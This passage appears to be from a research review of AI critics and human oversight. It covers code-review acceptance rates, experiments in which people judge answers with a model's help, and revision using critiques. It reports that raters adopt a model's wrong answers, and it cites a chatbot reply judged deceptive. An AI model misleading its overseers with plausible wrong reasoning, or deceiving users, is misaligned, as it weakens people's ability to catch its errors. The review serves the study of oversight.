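Codex often helped make the changes too. So for some pull requests, the same model may have written the code, criticised it and repaired it, while a person only approved each step. An author who approves a repair may not have checked that the bug was real.

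Trębacz and colleagues studied how much computation a critic needs, using problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier critic had reported and people had confirmed. They had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with different limits on its reasoning. It found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms and made the critic's confidence more accurate.

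This supports the idea that finding an error takes less work than writing correct code, at least for a model. But an earlier critic had already found every problem in the test, so they were all of a kind that such models can find. The test could not show whether any new problem GPT-5.1-Codex found was real. Recall here means the share of the earlier critic's confirmed findings that GPT-5.1-Codex also found, and those findings could be a small part of all the bugs in the code.

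At every budget, the critic found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall on Codex-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Its comments also led to changes less often on Codex-written code (46%, against 53% on human-written code). Trębacz and colleagues consider the critic similarly effective on both, based on these rates, but the rates and the recall test both suggest that it is somewhat weaker on Codex's code. The same underlying model writes and reviews that code, so it may overlook the same things both times. Codex's bugs may also be of a different kind, or people may care less about improving code they didn't write.

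### Five ways to count success

Four other groups have published records of deployed critics. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of a critic's use at the software company Atlassian, during which it made over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 repositories. A related paper, *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), examines the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to that critic. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three critics on open-source Python projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular reviewing tool. The oldest record, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), comes from the appliance maker Beko.

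| Critic | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, at OpenAI | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Atlassian's critic | The comment led to a code change | 38.7% |
| Atlassian's critic | Thumbs-up, among comments with a reaction | 66% |
| Copilot, open source | Someone marked the thread resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor, open source | Someone marked the thread resolved | 67.2% |
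| Codex, open source | Someone marked the thread resolved | 54.8% |
| CodeRabbit, open source | The developer accepted it, among comments with a reply | 36.4% |
| Beko's critic | Developers accepted and implemented it | 73.8% |

The definitions of success differ too much to rank the critics from the table. Atlassian's critic scores 38.7% if success means a code change and 66% if it means a thumbs-up. A low rate also doesn't mean most of the comments were wrong. Human reviewers' comments at Atlassian led to code changes only 44.5% of the time, about six percentage points more than the critic's.

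Most comments get no explicit reaction, and the people who do react are unlikely to be typical. Of 2,000 comments in the Atlassian sample, 557 got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 370 of those were thumbs-up. If every comment had got a reaction, the thumbs-up share could have been anywhere from 19% to 91%.

CodeRabbit's record is even less complete, because only 31,073 of its 332,693 comments, about 9%, got a reply. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to. This probably makes CodeRabbit look worse than it is, because developers who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have a reason to write back.

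### Liking a comment and checking it

The Atlassian data also show that approval is only loosely connected to accuracy. Researchers examined a separate set of 143 comments written by three models and found that 32 (22%) made at least one claim that the code change didn't support. One of these warned that a change was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, although the change contained no query.

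The researchers then had models judge whether the 557 comments with reactions were supported by the code. Of the comments judged supported, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, depending on the model and prompt. Among all 557 comments, 66% had a thumbs-up, so knowing that a comment passed the check hardly helps predict whether a developer liked it. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as good alignment with developers' preferences.

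Developers may have liked comments with unsupported claims, or the models may have misjudged the comments. The automated check also compares comments only with the diff, so it can reject a true claim about another part of the repository. Thumbs-up reactions are therefore a poor substitute for an audit, and the automated check may be too.

Developers are also more likely to address comments that are easy to act on. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers resolved or acted on 75.5% of comments with a code suggestion they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of those without one. The highest rate, 83.7%, was for comments that gave no explanation. Most of these concerned documentation, layout or names, where the fix is obvious. A critic could raise its acceptance rate by making more such comments and fewer about difficult bugs.

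Atlassian uses a ranking model to choose which of its critic's comments to post, and optimises that model for the share of comments that lead to code changes. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, that share is between 36% and 43% for comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. It is lower for comments about design, which often need broader changes or more discussion. Selecting for quick changes may therefore filter out some of the more important criticisms.

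### When the code changes but the bug remains

Most of the measures in the table would count a false critique, like critique D of the Python function, as a success if the programmer rewrote the line because of it.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example of a correct review comment. A function should reject every quantity of zero or below, and a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The programmer first reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated without fixing the problem. A second edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third fixes the problem completely, and a fourth, in a different function, causes the code to accept zero again. Someone who checks only whether the commented line has changed will consider the problem solved after the first edit.

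Alenezi tested that rule on artificial code histories containing 441 concerns. In revisions where a concern was still present, the rule treated it as resolved 72.9% of the time. Alenezi built the histories to include partial repairs and bugs that came back, so this figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in real projects.

A closed discussion is not much better evidence, and an open one can also mislead. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under comments that nobody had marked resolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the criticism but left the thread open. In 67, the developer said the critic was wrong, and in 112, the developer said the code was intentional.

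A high acceptance rate does not mean that review takes less time. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the critic, though it fell by about half on one project. At Atlassian, the median time fell by 30.8%, and people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. The critic may have saved them work, or they may have been looking less carefully. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests that linked AI agents to faster decisions in some cases, but not to better reviews.

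### What the critic never mentioned

Acceptance rates cover only the comments a critic makes, not the problems it misses. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) looked for what ChatGPT, using GPT-4 Turbo, missed. They took 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made on 179 pull requests and checked whether ChatGPT made the same points when given the same code.

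The AI reviewer repeated 45 of the human reviewers' comments, or 10%, and partly matched another 58. It also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing a human had said. The researchers examined 292 of these and considered 115 meaningful, or about 40%. Of the other 177, 68 were not meaningful, 86 were too generic to be useful, and the researchers couldn't judge 23. One of the meaningful comments identified a real bug that the human reviewers had missed in Certbot, a tool for managing website security certificates. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names, but it stored the shortened second list under the first list's name.

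The 10% figure sounds worse than it is, because well over half of the human suggestions were about refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and two good reviewers can easily want different improvements. Crupi and colleagues didn't measure how often a second reviewer would have repeated the first one's points. That overlap may well be low, as it was between Kim and colleagues' human reviewers of scientific papers. Still, some of the omissions were real failures: ChatGPT missed every error that people had found in the conditions of "if" statements, even when the researchers told it what kind of problem to look for.

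More context made ChatGPT's reviews worse. When the prompt included all the changed files and the files they imported, it matched only 4% of the human suggestions and approved 56% of the pull requests without comment. OpenAI found that more context helped GPT-5, probably because GPT-5 is a much stronger model and could search the repository for what it needed, while ChatGPT received everything at once. A current model would probably match more of the human suggestions than GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old.

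Newer models still miss recorded defects. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested several of them on 2,269 real reviews in which human reviewers had pointed out defects. The models were much more likely to miss defects that were complex or easy to overlook. The test still leaves out bugs that the human reviewers missed.

Whether a critic comments matters most when nobody else reviews the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of AI-written pull requests in popular repositories, although people may have read some of them without commenting. OpenAI's critic comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes alone, so the other 64% have no comment that people could accept or reject. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee of safety.

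Bugs that appear later would be better evidence of what a critic misses. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, but they give no figures. It is hard to know how much of that improvement is due to the critic without a comparison with similar changes it didn't review.

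## Experiments that give human judges a critique or similar help

How much a true critique helps oversight, or a false one harms it, depends on whether people accept it. To measure this, researchers have to compare judges who get help with judges who don't. Early experiments at OpenAI found that critiques help people notice more flaws. Experiments from 2026, mostly with other kinds of help, found that people also adopt a model's mistakes.

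### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write as many different criticisms as they could of a summary of a long text, with no time limit. For each summary, one labeller worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques written by a model, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful they were. The second labeller could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had hidden a flaw on purpose.

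Labellers with help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Many of the extra criticisms were minor, often about something the summary had left out, but the number of major and critical ones rose too. Labellers working alone criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

Help from the model led labellers to write many more criticisms of about the same quality. The misleading summaries provided a check on whether labellers were just accepting whatever the model suggested, because their writers had recorded the hidden flaw. Labellers found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged the other criticisms, and considered 71% of those from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labellers.

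The number of invalid criticisms still went up. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per misleading summary, and together with the two percentages this implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Getting more of both is useful if someone checks the criticisms afterwards, but less so if every criticism counts against the answer.

Assisted labellers also seem to have searched less for themselves. They copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted labellers found alone, but their total was only 50% higher, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own. Some of this drop is harmless, since nobody needs to write down a flaw that is already on the screen, but it means the model's critiques partly replaced the human search.

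The experiment measured whether people find flaws, which is only part of judging an answer. Every misleading summary had a flaw, so a labeller who believed a false critique of one would still have been right to call it bad. The risk from false critiques is greatest for sound answers, but the study had no ground truth for those. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

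### Editing a critic's draft

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a form prefilled with CriticGPT's critique of some code. The contractors could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added comments less often, which fits the pattern in the summary experiment.

The critiques that contractors produced by editing CriticGPT's were much more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, for both planted and natural bugs. They were not more thorough than CriticGPT's own critiques, but they contained fewer false claims and nitpicks. They still contained more false claims than the critiques contractors wrote alone. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments, though they left some in.

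In blind comparisons, other contractors preferred the teams' critiques of natural bugs to those written by unaided people 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to unaided people's about as often. Removing false claims therefore did not make contractors noticeably more likely to prefer the critiques.

This result is promising for collecting training data, where a thorough critique with few invented problems is useful. But it is weak evidence on whether people reach better verdicts, because the contractors were writing critiques of code that was known to be faulty.

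### A second look at "flawless" answers

The same team tested CriticGPT on real training data for ChatGPT, most of it unrelated to code. CriticGPT critiqued answers that one rater had called flawless, and when it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

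The two percentages describe different samples, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as good at catching errors. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate re-rating with no such selection. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, for example, a second rater working alone would mark down 60. If CriticGPT flagged 250 of the 1,000, raters who saw its critiques would also mark down 60 (24% of 250). If it flagged 800, they would mark down 192. The paper does not report what share CriticGPT flagged.

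Flagged answers are also more likely than average to be bad, so an unassisted rater might have marked down more than 6% of them. Nobody had an independent record of which problems were real, so the 24% may include false claims that the contractors believed. In a fairer test, two people would have reviewed the same flagged answers, one with the critique and one without.

The result does support using a critic to choose which answers to review again. Reviews that find a serious problem a quarter of the time are a much better use of contractors' time than reviews that find one 6% of the time. Prioritizing critiques that the reward model scored highly further raised the rate of finding serious problems and reduced the number of invented ones.

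### Choosing between two programs

McAleese and colleagues also ran the most direct test, in which a program could check people's verdicts. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition programming problems until some passed all the tests. Each contractor saw one passing and one failing solution to the same problem, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running the code. Some contractors also saw a critique of each solution.

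The critiques made no significant difference. Contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, and they did so with or without a critic.

The team suspected that the critic had too little computation, which is plausible given how they built the test. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve each problem, while the critic got one attempt to find the bug in a solution that looked good enough to puzzle an experienced programmer. The critic was also an early version, without the search procedure that lengthened CriticGPT's critiques. So the test does not show that critiques can't help with hard code. But it is a reason to be cautious about the other experiments, because only in this one did critics have to find bugs that no contractor had planted and no earlier rater had noticed.

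### When the help is wrong

All of these experiments used critics from 2024 or earlier, and none separated cases where the help was right from cases where it was wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made that separation in a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred.

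In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped raters by offering up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, rather than a critique. The rater then chose a final answer. Because people tend to accept whatever a model puts first, the researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

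To see where people gained and lost, Shi and colleagues divided the questions by whether Sonnet got them right when it answered alone:

| Questions | Share of all questions | Human accuracy, no help | Human accuracy, with candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The 76.2% follows from the study's other figures, and the 83.5% adds the reported gain of 7.3 points. Overall accuracy is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

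0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 0.625 without help

0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 0.617 with help

With the model's help, people did better on the questions it got right and much worse on the questions it got wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the totals. The questions the model gets wrong matter most for oversight, because those are where human judgement can correct it. People could correct the model on 12.7% of all questions when they worked alone and on about 7.1% when they had its help.

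A different kind of help had a similar effect. Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

Some of the mistakes concerned safety. Raters working alone rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, compared with 81.2% when they had the candidate answers and 84.9% when they had the smaller questions.

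### How a wrong answer persuades

Offering alternatives seldom helped raters notice that the leading candidate was wrong, though that was its purpose. When Sonnet's favourite answer to a deception question was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed candidate picked the right one. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so either its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing or the raters were already inclined towards the same mistake.

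In one example, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group. The chatbot chose the one saying "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. All three unassisted raters recognised this reply as deceptive. One candidate answer said the reply was truthful because the chatbot had not been told the user's gender. Another pointed out that the chatbot's earlier reply implied the user was male. Two of the three raters who saw both reasons chose "not deceptive".

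Shi and colleagues picked this example because the help had an unusually large effect on it, so it isn't typical. But it shows why people can be swayed by a reason that is easy to read. "The chatbot doesn't have this information" is simple and sounds fair, and readers have to compare the message with an earlier one to see the problem.

### How far to trust the figures

Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the changes. They collected data for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random, so the raters who got help may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results.

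The simplest explanation, though, is that people followed the model. A difference in skill would not easily produce this pattern, because less able or less careful raters should have done worse on both groups of questions, and these raters did better on the questions where the model was right.

On the questions that require looking up facts, Shi and colleagues let Sonnet search the web when they measured its accuracy, but not when it wrote candidate answers for raters. The candidates were therefore often worse than its measured accuracy suggests. Human accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points, from a level that raters had presumably reached by searching for themselves. There are only 300 of these questions, but without them overall human accuracy would have risen by about one point instead of falling slightly. So the loss on questions that Sonnet got wrong is a more important finding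 than the lack of an overall gain.

Some of the "right" answers are also debatable. On the questions about which reply a user preferred, the right answer is whichever reply that user chose, and raters could not see the earlier conversation that might have explained the choice. A rater who followed the model to a different answer was not always reasoning badly.

### Experts and planted mistakes

Paid raters from a general pool may be easier to mislead than experts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 12 people with teaching experience, using an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

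The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed from the original by at least two points. They told the experts to verify the AI's work because it could be wrong, but did not say that they had planted errors. Across 26 usable planted errors, the experts disagreed with the wrong score 44% of the time. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right.

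The experts caught larger errors more often. They noticed 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off. An error of four points means giving the best possible video the lowest score, or the reverse. The experts caught 40% of scores that were too harsh, which are the closest thing here to false critiques, and 51% of scores that were too generous. With only 17 harsh errors and 9 generous ones, this difference could be chance.

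The experts missed more than half of the planted errors, but they rarely acted on the AI's scores. They revised 17% of their own scores where the AI was about right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. An expert who didn't object to a wrong score therefore usually kept their own score anyway.

The AI sometimes caught mistakes that the experts missed. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts had accepted this as essentially correct, but the AI flagged it. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. This evidence is limited because no group scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's scores, and the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' own unaided scores, the gain was between 0.05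 and 0.10 points.

### Help with quotations to check

The best results among the newer experiments come from a tedious but conceptually simple task: checking the paperwork in debt lawsuits. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but only if the paperwork meets a list of requirements. For example, the creditor has to give the date of the last payment, provide evidence for it, and have sued within four years of it. The files average about 55 pages, and court staff in Los Angeles have around four minutes for each case.

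Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement, explains why, and quotes the relevant passages. A program first confirms that each quotation appears in the file, and the reviewer can open the page with the passage highlighted. When the assistant finds that a requirement is not met, its output closely resembles a critique of the creditor's filing with the evidence attached.

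The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, so the study can support a causal claim. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 25.9% less time on each. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search through many pages. For the requirement about the date of the last payment, accuracy rose from 78% without the assistant to 88% with it.

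Much of the improvement came from fewer false objections. Unassisted students tended to reject filings that were in order. When they said a creditor had failed to prove the amount of the debt, they were right 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students with the assistant. CriticGPT had the opposite effect on contractors, who made more false claims when they started from its draft. The difference probably comes from the task, since a quotation showing the right amount is enough to rule out the objection, whereas nothing so simple shows that a program has no bug.

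Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On the requirements that the assistant got wrong, students who saw its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than students who didn't. Shi and colleagues' experiment showed the same effect much more strongly. In this experiment, it had little effect on overall accuracy because the assistant was seldom wrong. The assistant alone averaged about 93% accuracy across the seven requirements, compared with 88% for students alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The difference between students with the assistant and the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

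The students had more time and better instructions than court staff do, and used the tool for one evening. People who rely on a mostly accurate assistant for months may check its answers less.

### When the judge is also a model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests critiques more directly than the last three studies, although its judges are models. It used five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model. In each, the stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the stronger model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the weaker model was given only the first copy's argument.

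The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising incorrect ones. In those three pairings, judges with the critic accepted wrong answers less often and rejected right ones about as often as judges without it. The critic had no measurable effect in the other two pairings.

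In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. It helped as a critic only where it was also clearly better at checking than the weaker judge was alone. In the other pairings, the two were about equally good at checking, so the judge had little to learn from the critic.

In the successful pairings, the judges usually worked through the problem themselves before accepting what the critic said. In the unsuccessful ones, they did so less once a critic was present. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that researchers examined when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. Instead, it took the critic's opinion as evidence and summarised it. This looks a lot like what the paid raters did when they followed a plausible reason, although the cause may differ between a model and a tired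 person.

The five pairings cannot show whether a better critic or a more careful judge matters more, because the unsuccessful pairings had neither. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models.

The critics were more likely to approve a wrong answer than to invent a fault in a right one, especially on the puzzles. The critics in OpenAI's experiments had less chance to approve wrong answers because their developers pushed them to find something wrong. A critic that can approve answers makes fewer false claims about errors, but its approval can be just as misleading, and it gives a person even less to check because it contains no specific claim.

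A single critique produced most of the gain. When the two models could respond to each other, the judge reached the same verdict as it did from their opening statements alone 94% to 99% of the time, so a second round of argument was mostly a waste of computation for labelling answers.

### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the help explains a surprising amount. In Shi and colleagues' study, the candidate answers went with a gain of 7.3 points where the model was right and a loss of 16.1 points where it was wrong. If a is the share of questions the model gets right, and people respond in the same way, the overall change in points is

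7.3 × a − 16.1 × (1 − a)

With a at 0.653, people lose 0.8 points. They break even when the model is right about 69% of the time. If the model were right 93% of the time, like the court assistant, they would gain 5.7 points, close to the 5.3 that Worledge and colleagues measured. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks and people were very different. Still, the same tendency to follow a model can look useless in one study and valuable in another, so an overall gain is no evidence that people can still catch the model's mistakes.

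The effect of help also depends on which verdict it supports. A critique gives reasons to reject an answer, so when the answer is wrong, even a false critique pushes the judge towards the right verdict. A candidate answer can support the wrong verdict on any question. This may be why help looked safer in the summary experiment, which checked its results only on summaries with a flaw. But the two kinds of help overlap. A candidate answer that gives reasons for calling a message deceptive is practically a critique of that message, and a critique of a sound answer can mislead the judge just as a bad candidate answer can.

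How quickly people can check the help is probably the most important difference for tool designers. A law student can compare a date with a highlighted line in seconds. A programmer who reads that a solution fails on some input may need most of the 20 minutes to confirm it, especially if they can't run the code. People can't look anything up to settle whether a chatbot's message is deceptive. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. A critique based on this finding would show the failing input or the contradicting sentence before, or instead of, the claim that the answer is wrong.

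The competition-code result may have another explanation. In the 2026 debate study, which used programming problems from a similar collection, a critic did help one weaker judge. But that critic was checking an answer that a copy of itself had written in one attempt, whereas the 2024 critic, a much weaker model, had to check solutions chosen from many attempts. The 2024 experiment is well worth repeating with human judges and a current critic.

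Finally, the experiments differed in when they asked people for their own judgement. Shi and colleagues' raters saw the model's answers before giving their own, so nobody knows what they would have said without help. The teachers in the EduPanel study had already given their scores. That seems to have protected them from the planted errors, but it also made them slow to accept good advice, since they left most of their scores unchanged even where the AI was right. Recording people's judgement first at least preserves it, so a disagreement with the model can prompt a closer look. This adds a step for every answer, and Dong and colleagues did not test whether that step was worth the time.

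## Experiments on correcting answers with critiques

Researchers can also test a critique by giving it to a model and asking the model to revise the answer. If a program can check the old and new answers, nobody has to rate the critique, which makes the test easy to run. The test also measures whether the answer gets better, which is what most users of a critique want. But an answer can improve for reasons that have little to do with the critique's content.

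### What to compare a revision with

A model may find an error by itself when it revises an answer, so experiments need to compare revision with and without a critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) made this comparison on 1,000 naturalistic examples. A large model resolved the issue raised in the feedback 89% of the time when it saw the feedback and 70% of the time when it didn't. For a small model, the rates were 53% and 26%. The 89% alone would overstate the effect of the feedback, because the large model could have made many of those repairs without it.

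Critiques also use computation that could go to fresh attempts instead. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares these options for Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven calls to the model: one answer, three critiques and three rewrites. A fair comparison therefore uses seven independent attempts and takes their most common answer. For models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the independent attempts did better.

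By contrast, *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that critiques helped more than retrying. It trained a critic alongside an agent that shops on a simulated website. Late in training, the agent's reward rose by 7.54 when it revised with the critic's help and by 0.23 when it tried again without the critic. However, these are average gains, and retrying with an unchanged model should barely raise the average. Retrying helps when a vote or a scoring model can pick the best attempt.

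The last comparison is between the wrong answers that revision fixes and the right answers that it breaks. Suppose, in an invented example, that a critic's critiques lead a model to fix 60% of its wrong answers and break 8% of its right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a weak model and 1,000 from a strong one:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 500 | 900 |
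| Wrong answers fixed | 300 of 500 | 60 of 100 |
| Right answers broken | 40 of 500 | 72 of 900 |
| Right after revision | 760 | 888 |

The critic fixes most of the strong model's errors and still lowers its accuracy from 90% to 88.8%, because there are so many more right answers to break. If p is the share of answers that are right at the start, f the share of wrong answers fixed and b the share of right answers broken, revision helps only when

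p < f / (f + b)

The limit here is 0.60 / 0.68, or about 88%. A critic therefore has to make fewer false objections as the answers it checks get better.

### Early results with summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models revise summaries either directly or after reading one of the models' own critiques, sometimes the one rated most helpful out of several. Each model then compared the new summary with the old one and kept the one it rated less likely to have a flaw, which helped prevent good summaries from being replaced by worse ones.

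The larger models seemed to improve on the original answers more often when they revised with selected critiques than when they revised without a critique. Unselected critiques gave no clear advantage. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision, and they did especially badly with critiques when they could not keep the original answer.

Choosing the best of eight new summaries worked about as well as revising with selected critiques, and took roughly the same amount of computation. Writing eight direct revisions of the same summary and choosing the best appeared to work even better. The results were noisy, but they gave little reason to use the computation on critiques instead.

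A more recent result favours fresh attempts more clearly. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to caption videos and to criticise and revise its captions. They scored captions by how closely the wording matched an expert-checked caption. The same scoring model chose the best of 16 fresh captions and the best of 16 revisions based on the model's own critiques. The chosen fresh captions scored 25.1 and the chosen revisions scored 21.4, although the revisions took about twice as much computation to generate.

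### Who reviews whom

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports counts of fixes and breakages for two strong coding agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent wrote programs for the same 116 competition problems, then reviewed both sets of programs. Reviewers could read the code but not run it.

| Writer and reviewer | Passed before | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Passed after |
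|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

If Codex had fixed and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about six and broken about eight, for a net loss of one or two. So most of the benefit would have disappeared just because more of Claude's programs worked to begin with. The actual loss of ten was larger because Codex fixed a smaller share of Claude's failures and broke a larger share of Claude's working programs.

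Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and suspect that Codex tends to start over when it is unsure. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the reviewer always had to return a complete program and had no separate step for deciding whether to change anything. The researchers didn't measure how often rewrites happened, so this explanation is tentative.

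Claude's success as a reviewer also looks less impressive when compared with its results from writing the programs itself. Its own programs had a pass rate of 91.4% at $0.23 per problem, compared with 89.7% at $0.44 when it reviewed Codex's programs. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the code.

The reviewers returned programs without explanation, so the experiment measures whether a second model can improve an answer. It can't show whether either model would have described the bugs correctly.

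### Written critiques on mathematics problems

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tracked what happened after each written critique. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems and solved 52. A critic then accepted each attempt or rejected it with a critique, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once. The critics were Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

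| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Of those, fixed | Right answers rejected | Of those, broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught more of the errors, but gpt-oss-20b's critiques led to more repairs. With 100 problems, the difference in final accuracy between those two critics could be due to chance, but the difference in false rejections, 18 against 1, is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

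Gemini's own false rejections did little damage only because it ignored most of them. It changed its answer after three of the 18, and all three answers became wrong. If it had acted on all 18 with the same result, it would have finished with 43 right answers, fewer than it started with. When few right answers become wrong, the critic may be accurate or the reviser may be ignoring the critiques, and researchers have to count ignored critiques to know which.

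Many correct rejections also failed to produce a correct answer. In 23 of the 41 cases where Gemini rightly rejected its own answer, it replaced one wrong answer with another. The same happened in 12 of gpt-oss-20b's 27 correct rejections. Those critiques may have given false reasons, or they may have been right and Gemini still couldn't solve the problem. The critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have missed earlier errors.

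### Giving up right answers

The task and the tone of the critique both affect how readily a model abandons a right answer. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) tested five models on cause-and-effect questions that invite a faulty conclusion, such as crediting a policy for a change that something else caused. The critic didn't know the right answers and checked only whether the reasoning supported the conclusion.

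Under the strictest form of critique, models abandoned between 21% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 32% (GPT-3.5) of their right answers. The net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 points for GPT-4o to a gain of 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama gained even though it abandoned 29% of its right answers, because only 41% of its answers were right at the start, which left many errors to fix. A model that started at 80% and fixed wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the same rates as Llama would lose about 16 points.

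To test tone, Chang and Geng kept the content of the critique the same and changed only how it began:

| Tone | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 | 154 | 54 |
| Authoritative | 149 | 188 | 39 |

Each row covers 1,130 answers. The sterner opening made models change more answers of both kinds, so some of these changes did not result from the reasons in the critique.

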